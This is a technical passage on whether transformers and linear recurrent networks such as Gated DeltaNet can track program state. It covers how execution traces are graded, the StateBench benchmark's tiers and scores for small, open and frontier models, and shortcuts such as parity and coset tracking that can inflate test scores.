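Traces also take space. *CWM* (2025), the report on the model's development, gives an average of 497 tokens for a full trace on a test with short Python functions, compared with 1,164 for reasoning in words. To save space, the format replaces the value of an unchanged variable with two dots. A checker then has to look up the variable's last printed value, but this lookup is still in AC0. Loops can make traces very long despite this shortening. On another test, Rahmani found that 4.1% of the model's attempts reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, almost as many as the 4.5% that gave a wrong answer.

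### A printout every k lines

A program can print all five values after every k-th line instead of every line. The grader then composes the lines of each k-line block in pairs, which takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up. It applies the result to the printout before the block and compares the outcome with the printout after it. The grader checks all the blocks in parallel and combines the results with one AND gate, so the depth is proportional to log k, however long the program is.

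The table shows the effect for a program with 1,024 lines.

| Lines between printouts | Printed states | Rounds of composing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (bare answer) | 1 | 10 |
| 64 | 16 | 6 |
| 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 2 |
| 1 (full trace) | 1,024 | 0 |

With k = 16, there are 64 blocks. Each takes 15 compositions, so the grader does 960, compared with 1,023 for a bare answer. The printouts hardly reduce the work, but they let the grader do more of it in parallel. With Barrington's circuit for composing two permutations, four rounds take 16 levels of gates instead of 40. The final AND gate has 64 inputs, and building it from two-input gates would add six levels.

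Suppose a submission skips line 500 but makes no other mistake. Every printout from line 512 onwards is wrong, but only the check for lines 497 to 512 fails. The other 63 checks pass, because each later block correctly continues from the wrong value printed before it. The grader learns that the values were right after line 496 and wrong after line 512, but not which line caused the error.

Shorter blocks also suit shallower transformers. The construction by Merrill and Sabharwal needs 45 layers for the whole program but 21 for a block of 16 lines. In their experiments, the fitted formula gives about 23 entries for a six-layer model at 95% accuracy, more than a block contains. But that accuracy is too low for grading. If a model judges each block correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes all 64 blocks of a correct trace only about 4% of the time.

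For any fixed k, the check is in AC0. It stays in AC0 if k grows only as fast as log₂ n, because a table with about n^6.9 rows can list the result of every possible block. If k grows like √n, the check is NC1-complete again, because any program with m lines and a claimed answer can be padded to m² lines with lines that change nothing. With a printout every m lines, checking the first block is the original problem, and the later printouts repeat the claimed answer.

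### Printing one variable at a time

A program that prints one variable after every line prints as many values as one that prints all five variables every five lines. But the first program's values come from different moments and may not help the grader. Suppose the program starts with the values 1 to 5, runs `b, c = c, b` and then `a, b = b, a`, and prints a after each line. It prints 1 and then 3. To check the 3, the grader has to know what b held after the first line, which the first printout doesn't show.

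In the worst case, the printouts contain no useful information. Suppose six variables hold the values 0 to 5. Each line moves the 0 into the variable about to be printed and rearranges the other five values arbitrarily. Every printout is then 0, and tracking the other values is as hard as composing permutations in S5. Such a program exists for any printing order, so changing the order doesn't help. Asking about only one variable at the end doesn't make the task easier either, as with spreadsheet cells.

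Typical programs are easier. If each line rearranges the values of five variables completely at random, each printout is equally likely to show any of the five values. The grader can follow a printed value forward because every later line shows where it moves. Once the grader has located four values, the fifth must be in the remaining variable. On average, this takes the last 6.4 printouts, or about 51 lines if the program prints once every eight lines.

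A trace can also follow one value instead of printing one variable. If the trace records that the 4 is in d and the next line moves the contents of d to b, the 4 must then be in b. Each step can be checked locally because the other variables don't affect it. A submission can therefore prove that the final value of a is 4 by recording the location of the 4 at each line, from start to finish.

### Learning to track from partial printouts

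*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn state tracking from such programs. In earlier experiments, a model received a series of permutations and had to give the complete state at every position. Siems and colleagues instead wrote the permutations as Python sessions, with variable assignments and occasional print statements that reveal part of the state. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models normally do. Printing the full state would have made the task trivial, because the model could have ignored everything before the latest printout.

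Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on sessions with 64 assignments to five variables, with printouts spaced one to four lines apart. When each line swapped two variables, the model quickly lost the ability to track their values as the printouts became sparser. When each line could rearrange all five, it didn't learn the task.

The researchers then trained three models with about 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer and two versions of the recurrent network DeltaNet. Training began with 8-line sessions and a printout after every line, and ended with 64-line sessions and a printout every 8 lines. Only one version of DeltaNet learned to track the variables reliably, and the transformer did not learn the task. In all five training runs, the successful version also stayed accurate on longer sessions with sparser printouts, such as 128 lines with a printout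 every 16.

The two versions of DeltaNet differ in whether they can swap. DeltaNet keeps its memory in a matrix, and each token multiplies this matrix by

I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is a number. With β = 1, the update erases whatever the memory holds in the direction of k, which makes room for a new value. With β = 2, it reflects the memory instead. If k points along the difference between two memory slots, the reflection swaps their contents. The unsuccessful version limits β to at most 1, so it can overwrite but not reflect. The successful version allows values up to 2.

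Siems and colleagues found that one of the eight parallel heads in layer 12 consistently set β to 2. Capping β at 1 in that head made the model much less accurate, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect. However, in tests with up to 64,000 updates, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found that recurrent models generalised only partly to longer records of the hardest kind.

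These experiments measure whether a model can learn to track state. They don't test whether it can grade, because all the printouts were true and a grader has to detect false ones. But a model that predicts printouts well could be used for grading, by comparing each printout with the value it predicts from the preceding text. The results suggest that a small transformer would need frequent printouts for this, preferably of the full state. They provide little evidence about much larger models that reason in writing before they answer.

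### When the code hides the update

In all these programs, the text shows exactly what each line does. Siems and colleagues point out that real code often doesn't show this. A line may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, or its effect may depend on another computer's reply. A model may also skip a long loop and estimate its effect, or it may have to work backwards from an output that several inputs could have produced.

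The reader then has to keep track of several possible states and their probabilities. If a program has a 50% chance of swapping `a` and `b`, it has two possible states afterwards. Printing `a` shows which one is correct if the two values differ.

A full trace is still easy to check when the program uses random numbers or outside replies. For each line, the grader checks locally whether any permitted outcome leads from one printout to the next. Passing every check shows that the program could have produced the trace, but not that it did. If the program also logs each random number and outside reply, the updates are visible again, and a grader who trusts the log can check what happened.

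Hidden updates also cause trouble for the recurrent networks that did well in the experiment. Partial printouts rule out some possible states, and the probabilities of the remaining ones must then be scaled up to add up to one. A network with linear updates can't do this scaling inside its memory. Siems and colleagues construct sequences in which a stored number halves with every random swap and printout. After about 150 halvings, it becomes zero in standard 32-bit precision. They show this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so other ways might avoid the problem. Frequent printouts of the full state also avoid it, because each one lets the network start afresh.

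### When the grader writes the states

A language model that receives only an answer can write a trace itself and compare the last state with the answer. As with the room swaps, a number of written steps proportional to the length of the record is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove this for every finite-state system in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, using a transformer with idealised attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that such proofs typically store the state in the written tokens, and the model carries out one step of the system at a time.

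If the model can compose 16 lines in a single pass, it can trace a 1,024-line program with 64 written states instead of one after every line. But for any fixed block length, the number of written states still grows in proportion to the program's length, as did the number of tokens that models used on the room-swap logs.

The model must also be able to read the states it has written. In experiments on composing permutations of five items, Li and colleagues trained some transformers to write out each intermediate result and read it before continuing. Others had to produce the same results but couldn't read them afterwards. Only the transformers that could read their results learned the task well. Those without written steps to read were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

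## StateBench: how current models score on each kind of update

The tests described so far each used one kind of record, so their scores are hard to compare. StateBench, a benchmark from November 2026, presents the same changes in four versions of increasing algebraic difficulty. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal describe it in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* and report results for small networks, open models with seven billion parameters and commercial models. The scores only partly match the algebraic difficulty. Models do worst on the versions that contain groups, but they also fail many items that constant-depth circuits could solve.

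### One sequence in four versions

Each item has 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and a scratch variable. A generator first writes a sequence of lines that swaps pairs of variables using the scratch variable and occasionally introduces a new constant. This is the hardest tier, which can be called "swapped". The generator then rewrites the lines to make three easier tiers. In the following example, a starts at 10, b at 37 and the scratch variable t at 59, and additions are modulo 100.

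| Swapped | Incremented | Overwritten | Written once |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ← a | t ← t + 51 | t ← 10 | t ← 59 |
| a ← b | a ← a + 27 | a ← 37 | a ← 10 |
| b ← t | b ← b + 73 | b ← 10 | b ← 37 |

The first three versions go through the same states and end with 37 in a and 10 in b and t. They differ only in what each line shows about the new value. In the last version, every line repeats the variable's starting value, so any mention of a variable gives the answer.

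The items have between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and the longest prompts contain almost a million tokens. Each item comes in six text formats: program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms, status lights and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose. The last format imitates RULER, a standard test of long-context reading. Each item has one correct and four incorrect final states, so a model can either choose an answer or write its own.

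Deriving all four tiers from one sequence is a good design because it keeps the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same. But the swapped tier isn't uniformly hard, because its items with two or four variables contain only solvable groups, as noted for spreadsheet copies. If the generator uses the four sizes equally often, half of the items in this "hardest" tier contain only solvable groups. Separate scores for four and eight variables would show more about the NC1 boundary than the tier's average.

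### How Gated DeltaNet overwrites and swaps

Gated DeltaNet is the main alternative to the transformer in these experiments. Like the DeltaNet models trained on program traces, it keeps its memory in a matrix S. Each token updates this matrix by the rule

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

The layer computes every term on the right except Sₜ₋₁ from the current token. As before, k selects a place in the memory and β sets the strength of the change. The vector v is the content to write, and the gate α, between 0 and 1, can fade the whole memory. According to *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the design, this gate lets the layer clear its memory more flexibly than the earlier DeltaNet.

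Suppose α is 1 and the memory has one row for a, holding 10, and one for b, holding 37. To overwrite a with 59, the layer uses k = (1, 0), β = 1 and v = 59. The first term erases the row for a, leaving (0, 37), and the second adds (59, 0), giving (59, 37).

To swap the original values, the layer uses k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 2 and v = 0, which would swap any two values. The product kᵀS is (10 − 37)/√2 = −27/√2, so 2kkᵀS is (−27, 27). Subtracting this from (10, 37) gives (37, 10).

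The matrix I − βkkᵀ scales vectors along k by 1 − β and leaves vectors perpendicular to k unchanged. The scaling factors, 1 − β and 1, are its *eigenvalues*. A swap needs an eigenvalue of −1, which layers that limit β to at most 1 can't produce.

In the simplest case, a memory holds one number h, and each press of a light switch replaces h with ah + b. With a = −1 and b = 1, h alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If a is zero or positive, repeated presses can only move h steadily in one direction or leave it where it is. Eventually the changes become too small for the memory's precision to register, or h grows beyond the largest number the memory can hold. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) generalize this result in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proving that a linear recurrent network of finite precision can track parity at every length only if some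 update has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. The proof doesn't account for rounding inside the multiplications, which can create a two-state cycle, as in the earlier example with two decimal places.

The theorem concerns one update repeated many times. Different updates can together produce cycles that none of them produces alone. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal give a pair of 2 × 2 matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1. Repeating either one never produces a cycle of two or more states, but alternating them takes the memory through six states and back to the first. These matrices don't have the form that Gated DeltaNet uses, though a more general recurrent network could use them.

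Swaps generate every permutation, and by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, groups of permutations and overwrites are enough to build any finite-state system. Grazzi and colleagues prove that recurrent networks can track every such system if each token may apply several matrices of the form above, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Gated DeltaNet applies only one per token in each layer. That suits a log of swaps, but a single update that rearranges five items can take four swaps. A later proof shows that Gated DeltaNet can still track any finite-state system if a fixed prefix comes before the record.

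Copying is harder than swapping for this layer because the matrix that copies one row into another isn't symmetric, while I − βkkᵀ always is. With one memory row per variable, a single layer therefore can't execute "a ← b" directly. It could treat StateBench's three copying lines as one swap, or rely on other layers.

### What each design can represent

| Design | Updates it can track at every length |
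|---|---|
| Softmax transformer, fixed precision | Written once |
| Softmax transformer, extra precision inside attention | Some but not all overwritten systems |
| Idealised transformer, logarithmic precision | All solvable systems, and no others if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β at most 1 | All overwritten systems and some counters |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | All finite systems |

The fourth entry is the new one. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal prove it by using one layer for each flip-flop in the Krohn–Rhodes chain. Nobody has determined exactly which counters this design can track.

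Mamba stays within TC0, but *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) reports that RWKV, another recurrent design, can express NC1-complete tracking. The paper also proves that logarithmic-depth circuits with arithmetic gates can simulate every linear recurrent network, so RWKV's extra power doesn't require processing the text one token at a time.

The table depends on the assumed arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues show that a diagonal state-space model with non-negative multipliers can't count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but can with unsigned integers. Developers often convert a model's numbers to integers to save memory, and this could in principle change what the model can track.

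### Small models trained on StateBench

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The hybrids combine attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

| Model | Written once, overwritten | Incremented | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position information | Declines just beyond the training lengths | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned |
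| Transformer with rotary positions | Declines at about 10 times the training length | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, β at most 1 | Generalises perfectly | Generalises perfectly | Learned, but declines just beyond the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Generalises perfectly | Generalises perfectly | Learned, declines at about 10 times the training length |
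| Hybrids | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Last longer with β up to 2 |

The swapped column fits the eigenvalue theory quite well. The larger range of β helps where the layer has to swap, and the transformers can't learn even the training lengths.

The written-once column is more surprising. The transformer without position information declined almost as soon as sequences got longer, even though these systems are all in C-RASP, which suggests that transformers should cope with longer sequences. Being easy to express in C-RASP evidently didn't prevent the decline under ordinary training.

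Part of the reason may be that transformers learn a separate method for each sequence length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 200,000 training runs, mostly on addition modulo a fixed number. Training transformers on one length hardly helped them at other lengths and sometimes made them worse at those lengths, while recurrent networks used the same weights for all lengths.

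The format of the training data also mattered. On sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, transformers needed about 1,700 examples if they read all the numbers before writing out the partial sums, but about two million if they had to give each partial sum immediately after reading the corresponding number. Recurrent networks learned better from the second format, which matches the way they update their memory.

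To explain why even the version with β at most 1 succeeded on the incremented tier, Petty and colleagues point to their proof that rounding can produce cycles. But the way they derive this tier may also provide a shortcut. In the example above, the variables only take the values 10, 37 and 59, whose differences are all distinct modulo 100, so the line "b ← b + 73" can only mean that b changed from 37 to 10. Someone who knows the three values can read the final value of b from the last line about b, without adding anything up.

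The shortcut works best with few variables. With 17 values there are more differences than remainders modulo 100, so many increments become ambiguous, though they still narrow the possibilities. Nobody has tested whether the models use this shortcut, and choosing increments at random would rule it out.

Other experiments make perfect counting over 64,000 steps look suspicious. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 entries, then tested them on sequences of up to 1,000 to measure how far they stayed at least 90% accurate.

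| Two-layer model | Light switch | Counter modulo 6 | Three shuffled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, several matrices per token | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Classical recurrent network with a tanh step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They attribute the difference to what happens to small errors. Suppose 0 and 1 represent the two positions of a switch, and an error has moved the memory from 0 to 0.2. Two presses should leave the switch where it started. An update of the form ah + b, where h is the memory, that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must also send 0.2 to 0.2, so it can't remove the error. Later errors add to it, and once the memory passes 0.5, the model reads the wrong position. A nonlinear step such as tanh can push 0.2 back towards 0.

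Chung and colleagues prove that every exact tracker whose updates are linear apart from an added constant, including Gated DeltaNet, has this weakness. The theorem applies to sequences that return every state to itself, which a sequence containing an overwrite can't do, because the overwrite erases the old value along with its error. StateBench's occasional constant assignments may therefore help the models on long sequences, but they can't help much at 64,000 assignments, where at most 64 are constants.

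### Olmo Hybrid and other pretrained models

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the mixed design at a much larger scale. The model has seven billion parameters and closely matches Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent text. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, so three recurrent layers alternate with one attention layer. Its updates allow β up to 2, unlike those of three other large hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5.

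Recurrent and attention layers have complementary strengths. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory and is poor at recalling arbitrary details from a long text, while attention can look them up. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of the two can solve some problems related to running code that neither can solve alone.

Olmo Hybrid trained more efficiently than Olmo 3, needing 49% fewer tokens to match it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to predict web text equally well. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gain came from a different method of extending the model to long texts, but Olmo Hybrid still scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. On code, where better state tracking might show, the final base model scored 32.4, compared with 30.9 for Olmo 3.

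This greater ability to represent swaps didn't carry over to StateBench. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal tested both seven-billion-parameter models and several smaller ones without training them on the benchmark. The larger models did well on the written-once tier and got about 90% right on the overwritten tier. On the swapped tier, every model scored at chance at every length, presumably even on items with only two variables. Each reported result is the best of the six formats, so an unlucky choice of wording doesn't explain the chance scores.

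The theoretical limits of their designs don't explain Olmo Hybrid's failure or Olmo 3's errors on eight assignments. Training on ordinary text may do little to teach a model to compose many updates without writing out the steps. Shakerinava and colleagues found a similar gap between what state-space models can represent and what they learn.

Lee attached a trained reader, like the one in the permutation tests, to the unchanged Olmo Hybrid. The reader recovered the individual changes from the model's internal activity. A program then composed them, producing the right final state for all 576 items written as code and 575 of 576 written as spreadsheet instructions. The reader was trained on both formats.

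Format made a large difference in other tests. Small pretrained models were almost perfect on written-once items that looked like RULER, but close to chance when the same items used spreadsheet cells. In another of Lee's tests, a reader trained on two other formats got no final states right on the spreadsheet format. A low score on one format may therefore reflect trouble reading the lines, even when the updates are trivial.

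### Frontier models: wrong answers and unfinished ones

Petty and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write the final state themselves instead of choosing from options. All four did well on the written-once and overwritten tiers. On the incremented and swapped tiers, their accuracy fell to around chance, which is close to zero in this format, between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

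Such a score doesn't show whether a model answered incorrectly or ran out of output tokens before answering. Lee reran part of the benchmark with an output limit of 16,384 tokens and counted wrong answers and unfinished ones separately. The rerun also had two further conditions. In one, the model extracted the changes and Lee's program composed them, and in the other, the model used a tool to run code. Each row of the table covers 30 items.

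| Model, tier and prompt length | Correct alone | Hit the limit | Correct among finished | With composing program | With code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, incremented, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swapped, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, incremented, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swapped, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 30 | 27 |
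| GPT-6 Luna, incremented, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swapped, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 29 | 24 |

Opus was right on every incremented item that it finished, so its 17 out of 30 measures the output limit. Lee rightly doesn't count it as evidence of lost state. On the swapped tier, Opus finished only six items, too few for a firm conclusion. (One reply reached the limit just after giving the right answer, which is why the total is four.)

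The two GPT-6 models usually finished but were almost always wrong. Lee gave them four times as much space and the high reasoning setting, but neither got more than 4 of 30 items right in any row. With the composing program, both got nearly everything right, so they could read the lines but made mistakes when combining them.

These failures are weak evidence about TC0 and NC1. The incremented tier contains no non-solvable group, yet the GPT-6 models did as badly there as on the swapped tier. The models could also reason in writing before answering, so the circuit bound does not apply to them.

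Length alone doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Going by the benchmark's median and longest prompts, 32,000 tokens contain roughly 1,300 to 2,200 assignments, and each swap takes three. That is probably fewer swaps than in the longest room-swap documents, which the newer GPT-6.1 Sol solved without a mistake. But StateBench items can have 16 variables, compared with five people in the room-swap documents, and have filler text between assignments. Testing the same model on both kinds of document would show which difference matters.

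The code tool gave good results with little effort from the user. The GPT-6 models made some mistakes with it, perhaps in copying or parsing the assignments.

### What high sensitivity shows about real code

To study how often real code requires this kind of tracking, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal use *sensitivity*, the share of steps in a program at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. If a later line overwrites a variable before anything reads it, changing the earlier value has no effect. A series of swaps only moves values between variables, so changing any of them could still affect the output.

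| Tier | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Written once | 0.08 |
| Overwritten | 0.08 |
| Incremented | 0.76 |
| Swapped | 0.75 |

This agrees with a theorem that, in word problems, the number of steps that can affect the answer grows in proportion to the record's length if the monoid contains a group, and more slowly if the monoid is aperiodic.

The researchers then measured sensitivity in CRUXEval, a test that asks for the output of short Python functions. They traced each function's execution on a given input and unrolled its loops. The sensitivity values peaked near the bottom and top of the scale, with others spread in between. They infer that the kind of tracking found in the upper tiers is important for understanding real code.

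The measurement can't show how much of that code is NC1-hard. The incremented and swapped tiers have almost the same median, although only the swapped tier can contain non-solvable groups. A function that sums a list is highly sensitive because every number affects the total, but threshold circuits can do this in constant depth.

High sensitivity may not indicate a group. If a function builds a word by appending one letter at a time, changing any letter changes the output, but finding the output only requires copying the letters in order. The theorem covers only a fixed finite set of states, and many Python functions produce lists or strings that grow with the input. Where the set of states is finite, applying the monoid test from the spreadsheet section to each function's updates would give a better estimate.

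Sensitivity helps predict which swapped items are difficult. The small models trained on this tier were less accurate on more sensitive items. Showing the models the least sensitive items first made almost no difference, apart from a small gain for the transformer with rotary positions.

### What models learn when they don't learn the full state

A wrong final state can still contain correct information. Li and colleagues studied transformers trained to compose permutations and found that those using the parity shortcut learned in two stages. These models first learned to tell whether the final permutation was even or odd, for sequences of up to 100 entries, and later learned to find the permutation itself. As sequences got longer, they lost the ability to find the permutation before they lost the ability to tell its parity, so over a range of lengths they gave the wrong permutation with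 the right parity.

Earlier training affected whether a model learned this shortcut. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually composed neighbouring stretches without it, while those trained from scratch tended to use it. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, whether pretrained or trained from scratch. When pretrained Pythia models were first trained on parity, they consistently adopted the shortcut.

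In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that parity is one case of a more general pattern. They trained transformers on sequences of 100 group elements. Beyond the first few entries, the models often narrowed the possible states to a class, but their predictions were split almost evenly among its members. The size of the class predicts their accuracy.

| Allowed permutations | States per class | Predicted accuracy within the class | Measured |
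|---|---|---|---|
| All of three items | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even ones of four items | 4 | 25% | 25.0% |
| All of four items | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All of five items | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In most cases, the classes can be found by counting the entries and ignoring their order. For five items, counting shows only whether the result is even or odd, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. If only even permutations of five items are used, counting doesn't narrow down the 60 possible results, and the transformers were correct about one time in 60. Shuffling the earlier entries hardly changed the models' predictions at these lengths, which is consistent with their mostly counting.

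Longer training didn't remove the pattern. After five million training updates on permutations of four items, one transformer was reliable only for the first nine entries. Beyond that, it identified the parity 99.7% of the time but guessed among the 12 arrangements with that parity.

Recurrent networks can learn other partial answers, such as where one item is. Someone who reads a room-swap log line by line can follow Ana alone, because each line shows whether she moves. But two people who each follow one room's occupant through half of the log can't always combine their results. If Ana is in room 3 after the first half, they need to know where the person who starts the second half in room 3 ends up, and the second reader may have followed someone else.

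Zhang and Li prove this distinction in general. If summaries of separate stretches can always be combined, their classes must come from a normal subgroup, which lets equivalent updates form a quotient. Summaries updated one entry at a time can come from any subgroup, and the resulting classes are called *cosets*. Standard transformers in the study learned only the first kind, while recurrent networks learned both, often passing through several stages on the way to full tracking. One network trained on permutations of five items went through classes of 24, 6 and 2 possible states. In the first stage, it tracked the position of one item but not the order of the other four.

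On even permutations of five items, six recurrent networks went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of only two items. Those two items can be placed in 20 ways, each leaving three possible even arrangements of the others, so the networks' predictions were correct about a third of the time. In four of the six networks, the average internal activities for the 20 placements lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. When the researchers replaced only these components of the activity with those from another sequence, the network continued from the other sequence's placement in at least 90% of its predictions.

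Partial answers like these can make a test score misleading. Suppose a question about a swap log offers five arrangements, and two of the wrong ones have the wrong parity. A model that can determine only parity rules those two out and guesses correctly about one time in three instead of one in five. A network that tracks only Ana could get a perfect score if the question asks only for her final room.
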